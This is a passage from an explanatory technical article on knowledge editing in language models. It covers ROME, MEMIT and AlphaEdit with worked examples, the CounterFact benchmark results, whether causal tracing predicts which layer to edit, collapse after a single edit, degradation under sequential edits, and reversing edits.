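- C = KKᵀ records how strongly each pair of neurons is active together across the stored keys, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the column Λ by the row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ gives a full matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

The derivation assumes that training left W as the best possible fit to the old pairs, so WC = VKᵀ. The condition on the new pair adds one term, giving ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the formula. The method is practical because the old values V cancel out, so an editor can use C without knowing what the layer has stored. Meng and colleagues estimated C by running the model on a sample of Wikipedia text.

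### The update worked by hand

A small memory, whose keys are pairs of numbers and whose values are single numbers, shows what C does. A positive value means Paris, a negative value means Rome, and W = (1, 1). The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 1), so its value is 2, and we want to change it to −1. In the sample of text, the key (1, 0) appeared four times and the key (0, 1) once. Both keys belong to other sights that are in Paris.

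C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1). The denominator of Λ is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and Λ = (−1 − 2)/1.25 = −2.4. The new matrix is (1, 1) − 2.4 × (0.25, 1) = (0.4, −1.4). A gradient step sized to produce the same output for k\* would instead move W along k\* and end at (−0.5, −0.5).

| Key | Value before | After a gradient step | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
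| Eiffel Tower (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Common key (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rare key (0, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | −1.4 |

The gradient step moves all three sights to Rome. ROME keeps the common one in Paris but moves the rare one further from Paris than the gradient step does. It minimises the total damage across the sampled text by concentrating the change in key directions that are rare in that text. Real keys have many more dimensions in which to do this. In GPT-J, a key has 16,384 numbers and W has about 67 million entries, all of which the update can change.

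To choose k\*, ROME runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random openings and averages the resulting keys, so that the edit doesn't depend on one context. To choose v\*, it uses gradient descent on the value vector rather than on the model's weights. It searches for an output of the MLP block that makes "Rome" likely after the edit prompt while leaving the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" nearly unchanged. The second condition is meant to preserve the model's knowledge of what the tower is.

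### The results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact benchmark to test whether such an edit generalises without spilling over. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, rewordings of it, and prompts about neighbouring subjects. The neighbours are subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other sights in Paris, and this makes them a harder test of locality than random questions. For 2,000 edits to GPT-J, made one at a time, the success rates in percent were:

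| Method | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND, a network trained to convert gradients into edits | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning inserted the fact but changed nearly nine in ten neighbours. Limiting the fine-tuning protected the neighbours but left half of the rewordings with the old answer. Only ROME did well on both. It did similarly well across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, scoring 96.4% on rewordings and 75.4% on neighbours, down from 78.1% before editing. All these figures use the traditional comparison between the new answer and the old, which Pohl and colleagues later found makes edits look more successful than they are.

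The generated text supports the scores, though. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine and worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit. After MEND made the same change to Curie, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist. For 50 edits, fifteen volunteers compared text generated after ROME with text generated after limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

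Meng and colleagues also used ROME to check the tracing results. They repeated the edits at different layers and tokens, and found that edits worked best on average at the last subject token in the middle layers, with generalisation peaking at layer 18. Edits to attention in the late layers made the model repeat the new sentence without applying it to rewordings. Tracing had picked out roughly the same middle-layer region, so this looked like good evidence that the facts were stored there.

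The edit is narrower than the prompt about Berlin suggests. *But is it really in Rome?*, a set of informal tests on the forum LessWrong, found that it worked only when the words "Eiffel Tower" were in the prompt. Questions that named the city instead of the tower still got the old answers. This follows from the method, because a prompt without the subject's name never produces the key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed statement needs its own edit. They presented ROME as a research tool for editing one fact at a time, but even a single edit sometimes wrecked the whole model.

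### From one fact to ten thousand

The follow-up method, MEMIT, removed the limit of one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, made two changes. The first was to replace the strict condition on the new pair with a compromise between old and new pairs. With the new keys as the columns of K₁, the change to a layer's matrix is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

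R holds the differences between the values the new facts need and the values the layer gives now, one column per fact. C₀ is C multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how much weight the old memories get. If we apply this formula to the two-number memory above with C₀ = C, the Eiffel Tower's value only falls from 2 to 0.33, so the tower stays in Paris. But the common key keeps a value of 0.67, and the rare one only falls to −0.33.

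The other change makes up for such shortfalls by spreading the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, counting from 0. For each fact, it first finds the vector that layer 8 should output. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between that vector and layer 8's current output, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after editing each layer, because a change in one layer alters the keys in the next.

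When the researchers used ROME to edit one fact after another, its performance began to degrade at 32 edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, it scored about 50% on edit prompts, rewordings and neighbours, roughly the same as random guessing between the two answers. MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% on the same three measures. On GPT-NeoX, the largest model they edited, with 20 billion parameters, MEMIT scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. Fine-tuning matched MEMIT on the edit prompts, but the fine-tuned model's text became repetitive.

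In a test closer to correcting errors, MEMIT also inserted 10,000 true answers from zsRE. GPT-J's accuracy on those questions rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, and it reached 89.7% on rewordings of them. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. The batch took about seven and a half hours.

Some relations were harder to edit than others. For the relation between a product and its owner, which is the closest to the Bell Labs example, better generalisation came with worse results on neighbour prompts. MEMIT can also change other facts about the edited subject, which neighbour prompts would not reveal.

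### 652 facts in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing by averaging over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, a fact with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite at that layer than a fact with a weak trace there.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, counting from 1. It scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. An edit that raised the probability from 10% to 91% would gain 81 of a possible 90 percentage points and score 0.9.

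The tracing effect is the fraction of the probability lost to noise that returns when the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers are restored. In one example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% as the location of the Space Needle, and noise reduced it to 0.1%. A restoration that brought it back to 46.2% would have an effect of 0.5.

Many facts had their strongest traces outside the band that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME still rewrote them. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the trace was stronger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

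Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in editing success they could predict. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failures at layer 28. But the result doesn't depend on these high success rates. For success on rewordings, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect brought the total to 30.3%. The result also held for fine-tuning, for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, for a different tracing method that sets outputs to zero, and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect location to matter.

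### Overwriting a fact where it isn't stored

One explanation is that blocks only add to the running vector. Suppose five MLP layers each add one point in favour of Paris over Rome. If an editor makes a sixth layer add eight points for Rome, Rome leads by three, even though the weights that favour Paris are unchanged.

ROME similarly searches for a value that makes the new answer the most likely one, given what the other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered over five or ten others. They write that many layers could store a fact, "and it happens that some do". This is close to the original conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact, though ROME also succeeded outside the middle layers.

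Hase and colleagues found their explanation a little surprising, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite a study of layer order in BERT, an older language model, and emphasise that swapping neighbouring layers does little harm. Hase and colleagues cite the same study, but emphasise that swapping layers arbitrarily does a lot of harm.

### Changing the task to match the tracing

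Perhaps tracing fails to predict editing success because it measures what restores the true answer, while a CounterFact edit installs a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, each closer to tracing in some respect. The table illustrates the tasks with their example, the Autonomous University of Madrid, and gives the most that tracing added to the explained variance in editing success under any of four editing methods.

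| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Install the answer the model gave under noise | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make "Spain" more likely | 3.2 points |

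Knowing where a fact was located hardly helped with erasing it. The link between location and editing success was strongest for Fact Forcing, and only with fine-tuning. This task copies the tracing set-up almost exactly, because the model sees a corrupted subject and must still produce the right answer. The noise seems to explain the stronger link, since amplifying the same answer on a normal prompt gave a weaker one. However, nobody needs to correct a model's answers to corrupted prompts, and even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

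### Two questions about location

Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt. But an editor needs to know where changing the weights will best alter the answer, which is a separate question. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. They also credit tracing with showing that the last subject token is important, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens.

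A second reply is that editors have been targeting the wrong components. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish the components that look up a fact from those that read it out and put it into the form the question requires. They suspected that causal tracing favours the read-out components because it scores each component by its effect on the final answer. Editing those components could leave the old answer in place when the question is asked in another format, as Elhelo and colleagues also warned.

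They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and some of the facts they used were about which sport an athlete plays. To find where the model looks up the sport, they trained simple classifiers to predict it from the model's internal vectors at each layer, and chose the MLP blocks where accuracy rose sharply. CounterFact answers don't fall into a few categories, so for those facts they first identified the components that write directly to the output, then the MLP blocks that feed those components most strongly. They fine-tuned only the chosen blocks to replace 16 or 64 facts, and compared the result with fine-tuning the whole model and with fine-tuning an equal number of parameters chosen by causal tracing or at random.

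After the edits, they asked for the same facts in a multiple-choice format. They also retrained each edited model on the original answers to half of the edited facts and checked whether the original answers to the other half came back. Edits to the lookup blocks held up best on both tests and caused fewer side effects. Edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which is consistent with what Hase and colleagues found.

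These results are fairly good evidence for the mechanism that Meng and colleagues proposed, in which MLP blocks look facts up and attention passes them on, but not for the reliability of the tool they used to find it. The experiments were limited because the researchers located the lookup by hand, edited groups of facts rather than single ones, and used fine-tuning instead of ROME's formula. But they tested what matters most for a correction, which is whether a different question can still bring out the old answer. Hase and colleagues had mostly measured whether the new answer appeared at all.

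### Choosing a layer in 2026

The recent studies leave little doubt that some layers are better to edit than others, but they differ on whether the best layer depends on the fact and whether tracing can find it.

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a revised version of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, Llama-2 scored 100% with the best layer for each fact and 99.95% with one layer for all. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, where GPT-2 XL scored about six points lower with the single layer and Gemma3 about eight. On the same dataset, the layers chosen by causal tracing scored 69% and 68%, compared with 83% and 85% for the best single layer. Datta and colleagues got better results by choosing the layer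 from the gradients for the old and new answers.

Some evidence supports choosing layers separately for each fact. *HiEdit* (2026) trains a separate system to select layers for each edit in Llama-3-8B, and its choices beat random ones, especially at protecting unrelated answers. In a small sample, it favoured layers 20 and 24 for music and layers 14 and 15 for diseases. This doesn't contradict Datta and colleagues, because the comparison was with random layers, not the best fixed ones. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three strategies on Gemma3, used as a model that handles both images and text. On a fine-grained test of generalisation, editing the last three layers scored 70.9%, editing layers found by causal tracing scored 75.0%, and editing layers chosen for each input scored 76.3%. However, causal tracing lowered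 fine-grained locality from 19.8% to 17.4%.

How well tracing finds good layers to edit seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of edits was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers even though the tracing effect had weakened. Two other ways of locating the facts agreed with tracing in both models, so a faulty trace is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream.

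The best layer to edit can also depend on the editing method. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter model entirely on invented facts about 120,000 subjects, so they could directly measure how much an edit damaged the model's other knowledge. Tracing pointed to the first MLP block at the subject, and ROME worked best there, but fine-tuning preserved the other facts best when applied to the last blocks. They conclude that tracing has limited use for choosing layers. However, a model this small, trained on such regular data, may not represent larger ones.

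Tracing a single fact may point to different layers depending on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced three sentences about the Eiffel Tower that all lead to "Paris", and the traces pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but someone who wanted to edit the layer that holds the tower's location would have to decide which trace to use.

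Researchers still use causal tracing, mostly to choose one set of layers for a whole model. *Moir* (2026), an editing method published in July, picks the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect, though its description warns that the weights there don't store facts in isolation. In October, *EngramEdit* (2026) described tracing as a step that either identifies the layer to edit or only motivates a fixed choice. The second use is easier to defend, because Hase and colleagues and Datta and colleagues both found that a well-chosen fixed layer works for most facts, and neither found that tracing each fact to choose its layer works better.

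The work described so far used models with at most 20 billion parameters. In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) tested models as large as Bloom, which has 176 billion, but they located a topic rather than a single fact. Without running the model, they searched the first matrices of its MLP blocks for rows that resemble the vector for the word "CEO", and set the closest 0.1% to zero. Bloom then scored 46% on naming the chief executives of large companies, compared with 92% when they zeroed the same number of rows at random. Its score on national capitals was 100% in both cases. Even at that size, some weights matter far more to one topic than to another. Correcting the name of one chief executive would mean changing the answer for that company without changing the answers for all the others that depend on the same rows.

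## The single edit that breaks a model

GPT-J came out in 2021, a year before Elon Musk bought Twitter. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the editing method ROME to add the purchase to the model with a single edit. When they then asked it for a story, it produced a broken-off word, a scrap of web code and a long row of opening brackets. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 55% on a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 50%, and from 61% to zero on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

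### How the damage went unnoticed

To find out how common such failures are, Yang and colleagues used each record in CounterFact to edit a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. Running full tests on every copy would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. GPT-2 XL scores about 68 before editing. Uniform guessing from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would score 50,000.

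The researchers counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. Single ROME edits caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B, or fewer than four per thousand edits. Failures this rare are easy to miss in an average over thousands of edits.

The usual locality score missed them too, because a broken model can still give the right short answers to the few prompts in a locality test. One edit changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edit got a perfect locality score, but the model's perplexity was 6,275 and its score on the physical-knowledge test was close to chance. Another edit moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto and scored zero on locality, yet left the model's perplexity and test results almost unchanged.

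### A denominator of 0.04

*The Fall of ROME* (2024), a second paper by Yang, Sun and colleagues, traced the collapse to a small denominator in ROME's update. The denominator is (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, where k\* is the subject's key and C records which neurons are active together. For GPT-2 XL, it averaged 9.60 in normal cases and 0.04 in the cases that collapsed, where the numerator was only about twice as large as normal. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives an update roughly 500 times the normal size.

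If both copies of k\* are the same vector, the denominator is a weighted sum of squares, so its terms can't cancel. But ROME's published code used two different vectors. In the factor C⁻¹k\*, it used the subject's key averaged over many random openings, as the method prescribes. Everywhere else, it used the key for the subject with no text before it.

The two-number memory from the Eiffel Tower example shows what can go wrong. There the average key is (1, 1), C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and the denominator is 1.25. Suppose that the subject without an opening has the key (1, −0.24). The denominator is then 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. This key currently gives the value 0.76, and to bring it to −1 the update must be

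(−1 − 0.76)/0.01 × (0.25, 1) = −176 × (0.25, 1) = (−44, −176)

The weights go from (1, 1) to (−43, −175). The edited key now gives −43 + 42 = −1 as requested, which meets the formula's one strict condition. But the edit ruins everything else in the matrix. The value for the common sight in Paris falls from 1 to −43, and the value for the rare one falls from 1 to −175.

### Why the first token matters

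The code had this inconsistency for every edit, so it doesn't explain why only a few did harm. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of nearly every harmful edit was a single token at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Arthur".

The first token has nothing before it, so attention cannot bring it information from other tokens. Yang and colleagues found that its keys look very different from those at later positions. The first tokens of harmless prompts showed the same difference, and the difference disappeared when the researchers put random text in front of the harmful subjects. It was also absent from the encoder of T5, a Google model whose attention covers both earlier and later tokens.

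For "Twitter", the key computed without an opening comes from the first token, while the average key comes from later positions. The two keys differ enough to bring the denominator close to zero. For "The Eiffel Tower", the key comes from "Tower", which is never the first token, so the two keys are similar and the mistake in the code does little damage.

Llama-2 does not have this problem because its tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every text. When the researchers removed the marker, such edits broke Llama-2 as well. Llama-2's own 21 collapses follow a different pattern. Most involve names that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and the researchers did not find out why.

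### A repair that lost the edits

The obvious repair is to use the average key throughout. On the cases that had collapsed, this kept GPT-2 XL's highest perplexity at 70.7, compared with 68.8 before editing. The original code had raised it to 26,085, about the same as guessing at random from half the model's vocabulary.

But the repaired method installed the new answer in only 5% of these cases, compared with more than 90% of normal ones. The success rate in these cases was 31% for GPT-J and 19% for Llama-2. The repaired method stores the new fact under the average key, but a prompt that begins with "Twitter" still produces the first-token key, which doesn't retrieve the fact.

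Yang and colleagues therefore also put random text in front of the test prompts, so that "Twitter" was no longer the first token. The success rate rose to 100% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but the models gave the new answer to only 17% and 33% of reworded prompts, respectively, and Llama-2 did not improve. This confirms the diagnosis, but the fix is awkward because whoever runs the model has to add text to every question that starts with an edited subject.

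### Many edits in a row

The collapse from a single edit was largely caused by a programming error combined with an unusual property of first tokens. But a model in regular use needs many corrections, and sequential editing, in which each edit starts from the weights produced by the previous one, causes damage even without that error.

In their first paper, Yang and colleagues collected the 107 records that had caused a collapse and applied them one after another, using four editing methods on the same three models. Nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 edits. MEMIT left GPT-2 XL intact, with a perplexity of 73, but only 23 of the 107 edits took effect. Fine-tuning raised GPT-J's perplexity about fivefold, which was not enough to count as a collapse.

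They also applied 107 ordinary records in the same way. Fine-tuning and MEND performed about as badly as before, while ROME and MEMIT did not cause a collapse. ROME left Llama-2's perplexity almost unchanged. MEMIT raised it from 37 to 100 and lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 68% to 49%.

### Writing only where nothing is stored

MEMIT looks for a compromise between new facts and old ones, so each edit may disturb the old ones a little. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed to rule this out. Suppose the columns of K₀ are the keys of the facts to be kept. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then

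(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

and every one of those keys still gives its old value, however large the update is. Such an update lies in what mathematicians call the null space of K₀.

The method takes four steps:

1. Run the model on 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia and collect their keys as K₀.
2. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ and find its eigenvectors, the independent directions in which the keys vary. The eigenvalue of each says how much the keys use that direction.
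3. Keep only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01. If these are the columns of a matrix Û, then P = ÛÛᵀ projects any vector onto them.
4. Solve for the update that best installs the new facts after multiplication by P. Extra terms keep the update small and protect the facts from earlier edits.

A memory with three weights shows how AlphaEdit protects the facts in its sample but can still change others. Let W = (1, 1, 0), with positive values again meaning Paris and negative values Rome. The sample contains two sights in Paris, with the keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the projected update can change only the third weight. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0, 1) and the value 1. To bring that value to −1, the update lowers the third weight from 0 to −2. Both sampled sights keep the value 1, but another sight in Paris, which the sample missed, has the key (0, 1, 1), so its value also falls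 from 1 to −1 and the edit moves it to Rome.

The protection therefore covers the sampled keys and combinations of them. It is approximate even for these, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and the method treats small ones as zero. If the key of the fact to be edited lies entirely within the protected directions, no permitted update can change its value.

In tests with 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100, AlphaEdit did far better than the other methods tested. On Llama-3-8B it scored 98.9% on edit prompts and 94.2% on rewordings, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. But after editing, the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover neighbouring facts outside the sample.

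### AlphaEdit at 10,000 edits

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) obtained nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table gives the percentage of edit prompts on which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
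| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

A score near 50% is no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions may be running out at around 5,000 edits, but GPT-J's results are hard to reconcile with this. After 5,000 edits, about 2,600 were failing, but after 10,000, only about 220 of the full set were. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. A measurement error at 5,000 edits seems at least as likely as the model regaining thousands of lost facts.

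Their broader tests are better evidence of a limit. Over the 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe.

AlphaEdit didn't work on every model either. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, but only 45% of edits succeeded on Gemma-2-2B. A likely reason is that Gemma-2 rescales each MLP block's output before adding it to the running vector, whereas AlphaEdit's calculation assumes the output is added unchanged. The method also failed on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, but that result is hard to interpret because the unedited model already ranked the false answer above the true one 46% of the time.

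### Weak signals and small disturbances

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than any one method. They start from the fact that a layer's vectors vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A disturbance that is negligible in a direction with high variation may swamp the signal in a direction with low variation.

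To measure this, they recorded a layer's vectors for n = 100,000 texts and used singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and a number σₖ for each that says how strongly the vectors vary along it. The typical size of the signal in direction k is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts the vector by cₖ in that direction, the relative change is

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

When Rₖ is above 1, the disturbance is larger than the usual signal. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest σ is 4,922 and the smallest is 0.0000385. A shift of 0.001 gives an Rₖ of about 0.00006 in the strongest direction and about 8,200 in the weakest.

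The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The strengths of the directions are extremely uneven. In the layers of Llama-3.1 that the researchers list, the strongest was more than four million times as strong as the weakest.
- A single edit is small enough for a linear approximation to hold.
- The directions stay roughly the same from one edit to the next. If every edit then pushes the same way, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

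The third assumption, that the directions stay fixed, is the weakest. After one AlphaEdit edit, the ten strongest directions in layer 30 were almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the originals. For the 2,000 strongest, the similarity was 0.003. The directions are least stable where the theory predicts the most damage. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this drift and argue that it makes matters worse in practice.

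A large R doesn't show that anything useful has been lost, because the theory doesn't establish whether the model uses its weak directions. One edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit pushed R above 1 in about 99.98% of directions in most of the layers measured, although most single edits leave a model working normally. MEND did so in fewer than 0.4% of directions in Llama-3.1, yet its performance fell to zero soonest when edits accumulated. Oddly, the average shift in layer 30 was 9.00 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit alike, so part of it may come from how the researchers measured it.

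They also checked whether R rises as performance falls over a sequence of edits. These are the rank correlations, where −1 would mean that performance always falls as R rises:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.42 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The correlations for ROME and MEMIT are strong, except for MEMIT's generalization, but none of AlphaEdit's are statistically significant. Each correlation is based on only a few checkpoints. Distortion and damage also both tend to grow with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. It plausibly explains how small edits could do wide damage, but there is still only weak evidence that models break this way.

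### The decline as edits accumulate

Their measurements of the decline itself don't depend on the theory. They had each model write out its answers and used another language model to judge them, which agreed with human judges in 96% of 250 checked cases. Llama-2-13B gave these results on zsRE, in percent:

| Method | Reliability after one edit | Reliability after all edits in sequence | Locality after all edits |
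|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 57.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 32.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 37.7 | 28.1 | 2.4 |

The unedited model scores only 12.6% on locality. The paper defines locality as the share of answers that stay unchanged, but by that definition the unedited model would score 100%, so the researchers must have counted correct answers instead. AlphaEdit's 2.4% is therefore a serious drop, but from 12.6% rather than 100%.

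Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, not in sequence, so their work doesn't contradict MEMIT's result of zero.

ROME edits also damaged reasoning. In a version of Llama-8B that DeepSeek trained to reason before answering, ten edits lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests by 2.7 points, and 100 brought it almost to zero. AlphaEdit caused little loss even after 100 edits. Some edits to this model produced the right next word, but the model then returned to the old fact in its written reasoning.

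The number of edits a model can take evidently varies, since 107 ordinary ROME edits did almost no harm to Llama-2-7B in the earlier experiment. Ren and colleagues don't reject weight editing altogether, though a simple method that looks facts up without changing the weights did better on average than every editor they tried.

### Other facts about the same subject

Some facts are riskier to edit than others. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented facts about 200 entities and 50 relations, so the researchers knew everything each model had learned. They then edited facts with ROME and checked the remaining facts.

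Models kept their original answers for more than 99% of the facts that shared only the relation with the edited one. For facts about the same subject, they kept only 17% to 57% of their answers, depending on the model. For example, correcting the Eiffel Tower's location would not change where a model places other towers, but it might change the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower's height or architect.

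The researchers also compared a pattern of facts in which connections were spread evenly among the entities with one in which a few entities had very many, as famous people and places do in reality. In the uneven pattern, editing a well-connected subject did more damage than editing an obscure one, but in the even pattern the number of connections made little difference. These models had at most 24 layers and read only three-token sentences, so the percentages may not apply to large models. The cause still applies to them, because ROME computes its key from the subject alone, and every fact about that subject shares the key.

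The same sharing makes later edits disturb earlier ones. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan et al., 2025) gives the example of changing a model's answer for LeBron James's team from the Lakers to the Warriors, and then its answer for his citizenship from the United States to England. After the second edit, the model may name a wrong team again. The first edit made the matrix return one value for James's key. The second requires another value for almost the same key, and the formula doesn't require that value to preserve the first answer.

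CounterFact averages only 1.1 records per subject, so it rarely tests several edits to the same subject. Duan and colleagues built a set of 22,064 facts, averaging 4.9 per subject, and tried six editing methods on three models. ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET did clearly worse when the edits shared a subject. The other three methods were hardly affected, but they were less effective to begin with. In GPT-J, the keys for two facts about the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1. The first of two MEMIT edits also succeeded much less often when both were about the same subject than when the subjects differed. Someone who corrects a company's owner and later its chief executive should therefore check the owner again.

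### Undoing an edit

An edit may itself turn out to be wrong, and the natural response is to edit the fact back. ROME's formula shows what this achieves. Suppose the first edit gives the key k\* the value v₁ and the second gives it v₂. Adding the two updates leaves a total change of

(v₂ − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where W is the original matrix. The first value has dropped out. If v₂ equals the original value Wk\*, the total is zero and the second edit undoes the first completely. But an editor without a record of the original value has to search for a new one that makes "Paris" likely. Many vectors do that, and the one the search finds will probably differ from the original in what it says about the rest of the tower's facts. The model gives the old answer again, but its weights are not the old weights.

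Re-editing can also harm other corrections. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) compares it with a method that weakens only the matrix components most sensitive to the unwanted edit. Re-editing preserved the remaining edits less well than this targeted method, especially when the researchers reversed 50 zsRE edits at once and some subjects recurred. The targeted method also usually reversed one edit more easily than 50.

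Another approach, in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), rebuilds the edited matrices from their weaker components, leaving out the strongest. In one example, MEMIT had changed an actress's mother tongue from Korean to French. The unedited model had continued the prompt with "Korean, but she has", and the repaired one with "Korean, but she can". The repair restored the answer, but the model's behaviour was only close to the original. The researchers also tried the approach after 1,000 sequential edits.

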